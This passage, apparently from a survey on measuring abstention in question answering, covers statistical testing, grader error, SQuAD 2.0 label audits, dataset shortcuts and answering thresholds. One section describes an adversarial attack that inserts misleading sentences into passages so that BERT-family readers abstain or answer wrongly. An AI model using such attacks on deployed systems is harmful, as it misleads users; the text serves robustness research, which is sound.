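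Holm's procedure corrects for this. Researchers sort the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) and compare the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The package *evalci* (2026) applies such a correction to every pair of models and every subset, including those a user wouldn't otherwise report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test of whether any of several models differ, which reduces to the ordinary paired test when there are two.

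These corrections still depend on using the right standard error. With a standard error of 0.40 points, the change of +1.1 has a p-value of 0.006 and passes Holm's first threshold of 0.0083. If the standard error is 0.83 points, the p-value rises to 0.19 and the change no longer passes.

### Small studies get the size and sign wrong

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Card and colleagues consider a new model that is truly 2 points better than an old one, where the two agree on 90% of questions. A test with 500 questions would detect the improvement only about 25% of the time. When it did, the measured improvement would average about 4 points, 1.9 times the true one. With 2,000 questions, power is nearly 80% and the measured improvement averages 1.1 times the true one.

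The exaggeration arises because, in a small study, only an unusually large difference can reach significance. Some of those large differences will also point the wrong way. Gelman and Carlin call the exaggeration an error of magnitude and the wrong direction an error of sign. In one survey they discuss, voting preferences differed by 17 points between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. They consider 2 points near the upper end of plausible effects. If that were the true difference, a study of this size would have a 6% chance of a significant result. Significant results would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and would overstate the size of the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average.

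The same calculation applies to a benchmark. Suppose a training method truly adds 0.3 points to a score, and the standard error is 0.83 after accounting for the grouping of questions by article. A difference would have to exceed 1.6 points in either direction to be significant, which is more than five times the true gain. About 6% of results would be significant. Of those, about 16% would have the wrong sign, and their average size would be 6.6 times the true gain.

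Miller gives a formula for how many questions a study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% level, it comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the difference on each question. When questions score 0 or 1 and the gap is small, v is close to the share of questions on which the models differ, or 560/5,945 in the McNemar example. Detecting a 1-point difference then takes about 7,400 independent questions. Half a point takes nearly 30,000, or five times as many unanswerable questions as SQuAD 2.0's development set contains.

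Detecting a gap of a given size takes fewer questions when the two models agree more often. Card and colleagues estimated that SQuAD 2.0's full test set of 8,862 questions could detect a gap of 0.56 points between the leading systems of 2020. That estimate is too optimistic for a claim about unanswerable questions alone, because it treats the questions as independent and includes the answerable ones.

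*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that sign and magnitude errors help neither to design studies nor to interpret results, and favors testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum worth caring about. The two approaches lead to much the same conclusion in the McNemar example. If the minimum is 1 point, an interval from −0.1 to +1.5 does not show whether the gain is large enough.

With enough data, even a trivial effect can be detectable. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured how strongly models respond when a prompt tells them how confident they must be before answering. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1, the average was 0.037, which was clearly above zero but well below the size Moon had decided in advance would matter.

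### Errors in grading and labels

All of these calculations assume that each response was graded correctly. Where a language model does the grading, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how its mistakes distort the score. Let q₁ be the share of correct responses that the grader accepts and q₀ the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. On average,

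observed score = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true score + (1 − q₀)

If the grader makes the same mistakes on both models, subtracting one score from the other cancels the second term, and the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1. AbstentionBench's grader was right 88% of the time. If it were equally accurate on both kinds of response, a true gain of 1 point would be measured as 0.76 points.

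Grading mistakes are worse when their rates differ between models, because they can then produce a score difference where no real one exists. Imagine two models that both abstain on 70% of unanswerable questions. A grader recognizes 95% of one model's abstentions but only 92% of the other's, perhaps because the second model words them less directly. The first model then appears to lead by 2.1 points.

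*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found much larger distortions when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. On the mathematics questions, the true difference in accuracy was +0.3 points, but Mistral Large's raw grades gave −4.6. On biology, q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models could make a truly positive difference appear negative with high confidence.

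Lee and colleagues' correction estimates q₁ and q₀ from responses that people have also labeled, but that sample adds uncertainty. In one example, where q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, it takes about 200 labeled responses to narrow the interval for a single model's score to 10 points, even with unlimited test questions. A 1-point gain would be indistinguishable from noise at that precision.

Adding more questions doesn't solve this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value less often as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed but left out the variation from the choice of grader and the wording of its prompt.

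Changing the grader can also change a study's conclusions. Moon compared three graders with hand-checked labels on 240 responses, and the graders matched 97.1%, 95.4% and 83.8% of the labels. Replacing the most accurate grader with the least accurate, a simple matching program, reversed the decision on two of the study's hypotheses.

Scoring exact match on SQuAD 2.0 doesn't require a language model, but it does depend on the labels. A 1-point change in abstention recall is about 59 of the 5,945 questions labeled unanswerable. About 400 of those questions may be answerable, if the 7% error rate in Rajpurkar and colleagues' hand-checked sample holds throughout. A model that learns to answer them correctly loses credit, so a small fall in abstention recall could come from better reading.

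### When small gains add up

A small difference that isn't significant on any one dataset can still be real, and averaging across datasets can show it. Suppose a method raises abstention recall by 0.5 points on each of ten datasets, with a standard error of 0.4 points each time. None of the ten results is significant, since each z is only 1.25. But if the datasets are independent, the standard error of the average is 0.4/√10, or about 0.13 points, and z for the average is about 4, which is strong evidence of a real effect.

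Wang compared two training runs of a coding model, which had diverged from the same checkpoint, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs had a z-score of 1.7. When Wang averaged each task's results over five successive checkpoints of each run, the z-score rose to 3.5. Averaging helped because much of the noise came from variation in the models' answers. It can't reduce the noise that comes from the choice of questions.

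Repeated small gains are weaker evidence of a real improvement when the tests are not independent. If six model sizes are tested on the same 35 articles, the chance selection of those articles can affect all six results. A single language model that grades ten datasets and happens to favor the new model's way of abstaining would produce a small gain on every one. The average also has to include the datasets on which the method failed.

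## What audits of the datasets find in the unanswerable questions

Even a gain too large to be noise may come from how people wrote the questions. If unanswerable questions contain the word "never" more often than answerable ones, a model can raise its abstention recall by abstaining when it sees that word. If some questions labeled unanswerable do have an answer, a model that reads better can lose points for answering them. Researchers have looked for both problems by reading samples of questions, hiding the passage from a model, and testing models on questions made in a different way.

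### What SQuAD 2.0 contains

Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen unanswerable questions from the development set and sorted them by what made each one unanswerable.

| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | The passage gives a figure from the Third Assessment Report, and the question asks for the fourth report's figure | 21% |
| Antonym | The passage says an extinction let rainforests spread, and the question asks which extinction made them decline | 20% |
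| Mutual exclusion | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers, and the question asks what it gave everyone unconditionally | 15% |
| Negation | Hospitals have outsourced some pharmacy work, and the question asks what they have never outsourced | 9% |
| Impossible condition | An army left a city and later returned, and the question asks after which battle it left for good | 4% |
| Other missing information | The passage says which bacterium caused the Black Death, and the question asks who discovered it | 24% |
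| Answerable after all | | 7% |

A sample of 100 questions gives only a rough estimate of each category's share. The 95% interval for entity swaps is about 14% to 30%, so the sample is too small to tell whether they are more common than antonyms. The interval for questions that are actually answerable is about 3% to 14%, or about 200 to 820 of the 5,945 questions labeled unanswerable.

A second manual check found a somewhat higher error rate. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, examined 230 questions labeled unanswerable, drawn from 50 passages, and judged 10.9% of them answerable. Sampling variation could explain the difference between the two rates.

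Yatskar sorted the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 into different categories. About 21% were "entity salad", meaning nonsensical combinations of names from the passage or invented ones, and another 21% rested on a false premise. Only 16% asked for information that the passage could plausibly have contained but didn't. Such questions made up 71% of the unanswerable ones in QuAC, a dataset where the person asking can't see the text, and they are probably most of what people ask about a document they haven't read. A model could therefore improve on SQuAD 2.0 by getting better at spotting confused questions, yet be little more useful to those people.

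### Unanswerable questions that have answers

One SQuAD 2.0 question asks how many different network technologies existed before 1973. It is labeled unanswerable, so a model that answers "about twenty" gets no credit, even though the passage mentions "about twenty different network technologies".

Errors like this limit the score that a perfect reader can get. If 7% of the questions have answers, a perfect reader would abstain on 93% of them, and at Yatskar's error rate it would abstain on 89%. Current models are already in that range. In the counts from Sekharan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 abstained on 91.5% of the 5,010 unanswerable questions and answered the other 426. At a 7% error rate, about 350 of the 5,010 would have answers. The counts don't show how many of those Claude answered, but a large share of its apparent mistakes could be correct. Further gains in abstention recall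 at this level may mean only that a model has learned to reproduce the labeling mistakes.

The plausible-answer score has the same problem. When a question is answerable after all, the phrase the crowdworker marked as plausible may be right, so a perfect reader's plausible-answer score could be a few percent instead of 0.

The network example comes from *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), which studies a training method and also audits AbstentionBench, which includes SQuAD 2.0. Kirichenko and colleagues had hand-labeled 300 responses to check their automatic grader, but the audit found no comparable check of the question labels. The audit flagged every question on which four models all made the same decision and it contradicted the label. This happened on 389 of 3,500 SQuAD 2.0 questions (11.1%), including both answerable and unanswerable ones. The rate was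 below 1% for a set of altered school math problems and above 32% for two other sets.

One of those two sets consists of moral dilemmas. The label requires abstention, but the prompt tells the model to reply only "A" or "B" and not to start with a phrase such as "I cannot". The other is a medical set in which most of the patient's history has been deleted to make the question unanswerable. But one question asks which operation removes the entire breast and offers mastectomy as an option, so it can be answered without the deleted history.

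Four models disagreeing with a label doesn't prove that the label is wrong, because all four were trained with the same method and may share mistakes. The program that classified their responses also agreed with the majority of human judges on only 84 of 100 examples. Still, bad labels made training methods look slightly more alike than they were. Removing the two worst datasets widened the gap in abstention recall between the best and worst of five methods from 12.6 to 13.7 points when the prompt invited abstention.

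Human graders can consistently make the same mistake. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) rechecked 468 replies that contained a refusal or a request for clarification, and reclassified 247 of them as abstentions. Many had been marked as incorrect answers, including replies that only asked which team the user meant. Two raters had both graded 19 of these replies, and both had marked all 19 incorrect, so high agreement between raters did not reveal the problem.

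### What the wording gives away

Hiding the passage directly tests for cues in a question's wording. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* trained a BERT classifier to predict from the question alone whether it was answerable, and compared it with question-answering systems that also read the text. The comparison included Natural Questions, which pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia articles, and TyDi QA, a similar dataset in 11 languages. The table gives the percentage of questions that each approach classified correctly.

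| Dataset | Always choosing the more common label | Question only | Question and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 94.1 |
| Natural Questions | 58.9 | 72.7 | 82.5 |
| TyDi QA | 58.2 | 70.2 | 79.4 |

On SQuAD 2.0, the full system beats the fixed guess by 44 points, and a system given only the question beats it by 13. On Natural Questions, the margins are 24 and 14 points. Cues in the wording of the questions therefore can't explain a high score on SQuAD 2.0, but they could easily explain a gain of one or two points.

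Some of these cues are legitimate. Of 50 Natural Questions examples that both approaches classified correctly, about a third were too vague or weren't valid questions. A model is right to decline those, but doing so doesn't show that it can check an answer against a text.

Other cues arise accidentally from how crowdworkers write. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found that 85% of SQuAD 2.0 training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable, compared with 33% of all training questions. They then negated the test questions automatically, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader". A BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 gave the original answer less than 3% of the time, while models trained on four other datasets did so between 48% and 94% of the time. The SQuAD 2.0 model could get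 this result by abstaining whenever it saw a negative word, so the result doesn't show that it understands negation better than the others.

Only about 9% of the unanswerable questions in the hand check involved negation, so this cue could explain a small gain but not a large one. The model that Hou and colleagues trained correctly abstained on about 103 more questions than the next-best model. If 9% of the 5,945 questions involve negation, abstaining on an extra 19% of the negation questions would produce the whole lead.

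Sen and Saffari also tested their SQuAD 2.0 model with the question deleted. It scored 49.5 F1, compared with 75.6 normally. A program that always abstains would score 50.1 on the same set, so the model probably abstained on nearly everything. Abstaining is sensible when the question is missing, so the score probably isn't evidence of a shortcut.

Word overlap is a more serious concern. Although the crowdworkers had to write questions relevant to the passage, Sen and Saffari found that fewer of their models recognized an unanswerable question when it shared more words with the passage. Answerable questions with more overlap got more correct answers. One would expect both patterns from models that answer when the words match.

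### How the method of construction changes the difficulty

In Rajpurkar and colleagues' comparison, machine-made unanswerable questions were much easier than crowd-written ones, although the answerable questions stayed the same and each system trained on the kind of unanswerable question it was tested on.

The gap between systems also depended on how the unanswerable questions were made. DocQA beat BiDAF-No-Answer by 2.2 F1 points on the crowd-written questions and by 2.6 when the unanswerable questions came from other paragraphs. When a program made them by swapping words according to rules, both systems scored 84.8, so a test on that set alone would have shown no improvement.

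Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) showed in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* that questions paired with random passages are especially easy to recognize as unanswerable. They trained a T5-XL language model on Natural Questions, including some questions paired with random passages, for which the right response was "unanswerable". They then had ChatGPT write two harder kinds of passage. One discussed the question without giving the answer, and the other mentioned the answer in an unrelated context. For example, when the question was who played King Joffrey, a passage of the first kind praised the actor without naming him. The table shows how often the model abstained.

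| Training data | Random passage | Discusses the question | Mentions the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions with random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| The same, plus unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The first model had apparently learned to abstain when the passage and the question were about different subjects. That is of little use in a search system, which usually returns passages on the right subject. Its score of 98% on random passages did not show that the model could tell whether a relevant passage contained an answer.

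The improvement after training on SQuAD 2.0 is harder to interpret. The published comparison gives only abstention rates, so it doesn't show whether the model also began to abstain on answerable questions. The passage about King Joffrey names no actor. If the other passages are similar, a model could succeed by abstaining whenever it finds no phrase of the right type.

### A shortcut that models learned from SQuAD 2.0

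Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, suspected that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 find the sentence most similar to the question and abstain if that sentence contradicts it. To test this, they added a misleading sentence to the passage for each of a set of answerable questions. In one example, the question is what choice is typically left independent to keep a discussion abstract, and the answer in the passage is "encoding". They added a sentence that repeats most of the question's wording, but in which the "base64 choice" is left "not independent". The original answer is still in the passage and remains correct.

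They tried this on three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT), each trained on SQuAD 2.0. F1 fell by 57 to 61 points. On 38% to 45% of the questions, the model went from answering correctly to abstaining. On another 18% to 23%, it switched to a wrong answer.

The abstentions fit the suspected shortcut, because a reader who checked the whole passage would still find the answer. But Tran and colleagues tried this attack only on models trained on SQuAD 2.0, so their results alone can't show how much of the fall is due to that training.

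Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, also trained the three models on SQuAD AGent, which has the same answerable questions as SQuAD 2.0 but makes its unanswerable ones by pairing existing questions with passages found in a search for answers. Under the same attack, average F1 fell by 43 points for models trained on SQuAD AGent and by 54 for those trained on SQuAD 2.0. Much of the weakness therefore doesn't depend on crowd-written questions, although they seem to make it worse.

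Tran and Kretchmar raised F1 under the attack from 29.7 to 62.0 by giving about 20% of the answerable training questions a second, artificial answer and changing how training penalized errors. Changing the penalty alone didn't help. This suggests that the models had relied on every training question having at most one answer, which let them stop at the first sentence that seemed relevant.

### Checking a gain on a second kind of question

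The same study tested whether models that learn to abstain on one kind of unanswerable question also abstain on another. Abstention recall, averaged over the three models, was as follows.

| Trained on | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on SQuAD AGent |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 76.1% | 47.3% |
| SQuAD AGent | 27.4% | 78.8% |

Transfer was poor in both directions. For RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0, the gap between the two tests also widened as training continued, which someone following only the steadily rising SQuAD 2.0 score would have missed.

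Whether the passage contained a plausible answer also mattered. On a third dataset, ACE-whQA, the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstained on 60.8% of unanswerable questions when the passage contained nothing of the type the question asked for, but on only 40.2% when it contained something of that type. A second test whose passages lack plausible answers would therefore be too easy, and could not confirm a gain on questions that have them.

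A second kind of question can also reveal differences that don't show up on SQuAD 2.0. Tran and Kretchmar's new training method averaged 79.8 across SQuAD 2.0's answerable and unanswerable questions, compared with 79.7 for the standard method. On SQuAD AGent's unanswerable questions, the new method scored 18.4 points higher. Part of that lead probably came from answering less often, since the new method scored 4.9 points lower on the answerable questions.

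A gain on SQuAD 2.0 alone is therefore evidence about questions that someone wrote while looking at the passage, often by altering an answerable question. Showing that a model has become better at noticing missing answers in general requires a second test, such as real questions paired with relevant passages that lack the answer. That test should also include answerable questions, so that a model that merely abstains more often doesn't appear to have improved. A gain that appears only on SQuAD 2.0 may still be real but limited to the kind of questions in that dataset.

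The risk is greatest for models trained on SQuAD 2.0's own training questions, because they had the most chance to learn the crowdworkers' habits. The experiments on shortcuts and transfer all used such models, most of them far smaller than current chatbots, so the results don't show how often a chatbot without that training would make the same mistakes.

### Why artificial questions are still useful

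With artificial questions, researchers can change one thing at a time. For example, they can replace one name in an answerable question, keep the passage the same, and see whether the model switches from answering to abstaining. They can also make sure the passage contains a plausible wrong answer. Natural questions differ in subject, clarity and quality of the retrieved text all at once, so it is harder to tell why a model failed.

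Labels on naturally occurring questions are no cleaner. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* examined 450 Natural Questions examples that annotators had unanimously called unanswerable. The annotators had missed an answer in the article for 8% of them, about the same error rate as in SQuAD 2.0. Another 38% were too ambiguous, subjective or badly formed to have a single answer. In samples from TyDi QA, the share with a missed answer ranged from 1% in Korean to 18% in Bengali, although the Bengali sample had only 50 questions.

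Training on the artificial questions can also make models more resistant to attack, even when the ordinary score doesn't show it. In another attack by Tran and colleagues, the added sentence gave a wrong answer to a similar question. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 at first seemed no more resistant to it than models trained on SQuAD 1.1, which has no unanswerable questions, but many of their errors were abstentions. When Tran and colleagues made the SQuAD 2.0 models answer every question, those models scored 4.6 to 7.2 F1 points higher under attack than the SQuAD 1.1 models. Across five other datasets, they averaged 42.3 under attack, compared with 39.3 for the SQuAD 1.1 models, although they scored slightly lower without the attack.

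## Experiments that change how readily a model answers

A model can score higher on unanswerable questions just by answering fewer questions of every kind. Auditing the questions can't rule this out, because it can happen even when every label is correct and the wording contains no cues. Researchers get more direct evidence by changing how readily a model answers and checking which scores change. Two of these interventions shifted the abstention rate by 60 to 70 percentage points with little sign of a change in ability.

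### How an answering threshold works

Suppose a system assigns each question a confidence, between 0 and 1, that the passage contains the answer. Its confidences for ten questions are:

- Answerable questions: 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40
- Unanswerable questions: 0.70, 0.50, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10

With an answering threshold of 0.30, the system abstains only on the two unanswerable questions at 0.20 and 0.10. Raising the threshold to 0.45 makes it abstain on one more unanswerable question (at 0.35) but also on an answerable one (at 0.40).

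| Answering threshold | Abstention recall | Over-abstention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.45 | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.55 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.72 | 100% | 40% | 30% |

Abstention recall rises from 0% to 100%, although the ten confidences never changed. Someone who looked only at recall would miss that the system now declines two of the answerable questions.

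The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots abstention recall against over-abstention for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the system answers everything, and ends at the top right, where the system abstains on everything. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve. Better discrimination produces a different curve that passes closer to the top left corner, where the system abstains on every unanswerable question and on no answerable ones.

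The area under the curve summarizes discrimination in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. In the example, the answerable question has the higher confidence in 22 of the 25 such pairs, so the area is 0.88. Confidences assigned at random would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The area doesn't depend on the threshold or on the ratio of answerable to unanswerable questions. It also doesn't measure whether the system's answers are right, so a system with an area of 1 could still get every answerable question wrong.

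### Comparing models at the same coverage

Papers often report results at a single threshold, which gives one point on the plot for each model. If one model has both higher abstention recall and higher over-abstention than another, the two points could lie on the same curve or on different ones.

Signal detection theory offers a way to estimate the difference from single points. It assumes that a system's evidence about the two kinds of question follows two bell curves with the same spread. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use it to study when models decide to act. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centers of the two bell curves, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. For abstention, the formulas are

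d′ = z(abstention recall) − z(over-abstention)

c = −½ × [z(abstention recall) + z(over-abstention)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A positive c means that the system leans toward answering, and a negative c means that it leans toward abstaining. Here are two hypothetical models, tested on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Model | Abstention recall | Over-abstention | Coverage | d′ | c |
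|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 70% | 10% | 60% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| H | 78% | 22% | 50% | 1.54 | 0 |

Model H has the higher abstention recall, but G is better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The formulas predict that raising G's threshold until its coverage also falls to 50% would give it an abstention recall of about 82% and over-abstention of about 18%, both better than H's.

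This is a comparison at matched coverage, meaning both models abstain the same number of times. Neither model can gain by abstaining more, and each extra correct abstention means one fewer over-abstention. If researchers have a model's confidence on each question, they can move the threshold directly without assuming bell curves.

Raw counts are sometimes enough to judge whether one model abstains more only because it has a higher threshold for answering. In the SQuAD 2.0 results from Sekharan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 abstained on 138 more unanswerable questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro and on six fewer answerable ones. Raising the threshold adds abstentions on both kinds of question, so a higher threshold alone is unlikely to explain Claude's lead in abstention recall.

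Chatbots usually don't give a confidence for each question, but researchers can get several points on the curve by changing the prompt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) does this for refusals of unsafe requests, with one point for each family of system prompts. A rate of 0% or 100% would make z infinite, so the calculation adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. According to the title, the prompts changed the models' tendency to refuse more than their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

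The assumption that discrimination stays fixed is only approximately true. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI. Telling them that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, changed the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text regardless of the stated percentage. Reversing the order of the answer options changed the criterion (c) by 0.78 on average and discrimination (d′) by 0.16. A small difference in d′ between two studies could therefore come from prompt layout.

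Dong and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) on a test of when to use a software tool, but made opposite errors. Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

They also changed the criterion directly, by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it ran. With this change, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model used the tool on 55% of examples, up from 37%. They then trained models to imitate their own altered versions, which shifted the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity and also shifted the criterion. Ordinary training on unanswerable questions may do both as well, so a gain after such training could come partly from higher sensitivity and partly from a shifted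 criterion.

### Moving the threshold in U-Net

Sun and colleagues varied the threshold of their SQuAD 2.0 system, U-Net, after training it. At a threshold of 0, the system answered every question. At 0.5, its F1 scores on answerable and unanswerable questions were similar. Above 0.5, the score on unanswerable questions rose and the score on answerable ones fell, while the overall score improved slightly. They chose 0.7 for their official submission.

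They needed a higher threshold because unanswerable questions are more common in SQuAD 2.0's test set than in its training set. A system that has learned the training set's proportion therefore answers too readily at test time.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same setting. Let p be the probability that a question is answerable and k the average F1 of the system's answer if it is. Answering earns p × k on average and abstaining earns 1 − p, so the system should answer when

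p / (1 − p) > 1 / k

U-Net's F1 on answerable questions was 84.8 when it didn't have to decide whether to abstain. With k = 0.848, the odds that a question is answerable must be above 1.18 for answering to be the better choice. The training set has about two answerable questions for each unanswerable one, and the test set has about one, so the system's odds are about twice what they should be. The cut-off for them is therefore 2.36, or a probability of 0.70. The close match is probably partly luck, since the calculation assumes accurate probabilities and answers of equal quality on every question.

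Two papers could report different abstention recalls for the same trained system because one adjusted the threshold and the other left it at 0.5. The difference would be repeatable and might be statistically significant, but it wouldn't show a difference in reading ability.

### Training on more unanswerable questions

Researchers can also make a model answer less often by changing its training examples. Pavlović (2023), in *Extracting Psychological Indicators Using Question Answering*, took a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD 2.0 and trained it further on Reddit comments. Each question asked which part of a comment indicated a personality trait, such as extroversion. To make a question unanswerable, Pavlović asked about a trait that the comment didn't show.

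Pavlović trained three versions, with unanswerable questions making up 20%, 33% or 66% of the examples. The table gives their exact-match scores. The last column shows the overall score recalculated for a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Unanswerable share in training | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions | Overall | Overall on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
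| 20% | 75.75 | 67.85 | 73.67 | 71.8 |
| 33% | 82.82 | 71.47 | 79.83 | 77.1 |
| 66% | 92.75 | 62.18 | 84.70 | 77.5 |

Between 20% and 33%, the scores on both kinds of question rose, so greater reluctance to answer can't be the whole explanation. Between 33% and 66%, the score on unanswerable questions rose by 9.9 points and the score on answerable ones fell by 9.3, as one would expect from a higher threshold for answering.

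The overall score still rose by almost five points at that last step, because 73,071 of the 99,663 test questions were unanswerable. The two versions would score nearly the same if half the questions were unanswerable, and the 33% version would score higher if fewer than about 48% were. Pavlović noticed the imbalance and recommended the 33% version despite its lower overall score.

Some of the loss on answerable questions may instead come from training on fewer answerable examples. Pavlović replaced answerable examples with unanswerable ones, so the 66% version was trained on only about half as many answerable examples as the 33% version. The published scores don't separate abstentions from wrong answers. Exact match was about 85% of F1 on the answerable questions before the last step and 86% after it, so the answers the model did give were probably about as precise as before. That fits an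 increase in abstention, but it's weak evidence, especially since Pavlović trained each version only once.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks have no unanswerable questions and give no credit for abstaining, so their scores favor a low threshold for answering. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

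Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, make this point more generally. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, abstaining is never the best choice, however unlikely the model's best guess is to be right. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

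SQuAD 2.0 is different because abstaining earns credit on about half its questions. But a system that is sure a question is answerable still risks no credit by guessing which phrase is the answer.

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that all have answers. They asked the questions first as written, then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only fully correct answers would earn credit.

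| Prompt | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Question only | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini appears to have more knowledge. When both models answer nearly every question, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead. The second comparison is the better guide to the models' knowledge because they answer nearly the same share of questions.

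The table also shows that GPT-5-mini chose fairly well when to abstain. Without the extra line, it was right on about 43% of the questions it answered. The line led it to answer another 61.7% of the questions but raised its share of correct answers by only 5.8 points, so it was right on about 9% of the extra ones. A model that abstained at random would have been about as accurate on the extra questions as on the others.

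To stop rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t, a number between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p on average, so it should answer only when p is greater than t. A penalty for errors has the same effect. If abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points, the break-even chance is

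t = L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 therefore sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%.

They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers the question twice, judges whether the two responses agree, and abstains if they don't. The next table gives average scores for prompts that didn't mention the scoring rule.

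| Model | No penalty, ordinary | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1, ordinary | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Both halves of the table use the same responses but score them differently. The check lowers every model's score when errors carry no penalty and raises it when each error loses a point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

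When the prompts did state the rule, the models generally abstained more as t rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence.

### Stating a threshold in the prompt

A model may abstain more under a stated rule without following the rule, because the prompt also tells it that abstaining is acceptable. That message could increase abstention whatever number the prompt gives. Moon separated the two influences by changing the number while keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and by adding a line that named the abstention reply.

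The main experiment used 12 checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, from three training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. All the questions had answers, so every abstention would count as over-abstention under the usual benchmark labels. Many abstentions were still reasonable, because the checkpoints got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer.

The added line was "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." With t at 0.75, it raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise. The table gives abstention rates for the 12 checkpoints and some of the other models Moon tested.

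| Model | No line, no rule | No line, t = 0.5 | No line, t = 0.9 | With line, no rule | With line, t = 0.5 | With line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | 4% | 24% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 12% | 80% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 2% | 8% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 10% | 28% | 29% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
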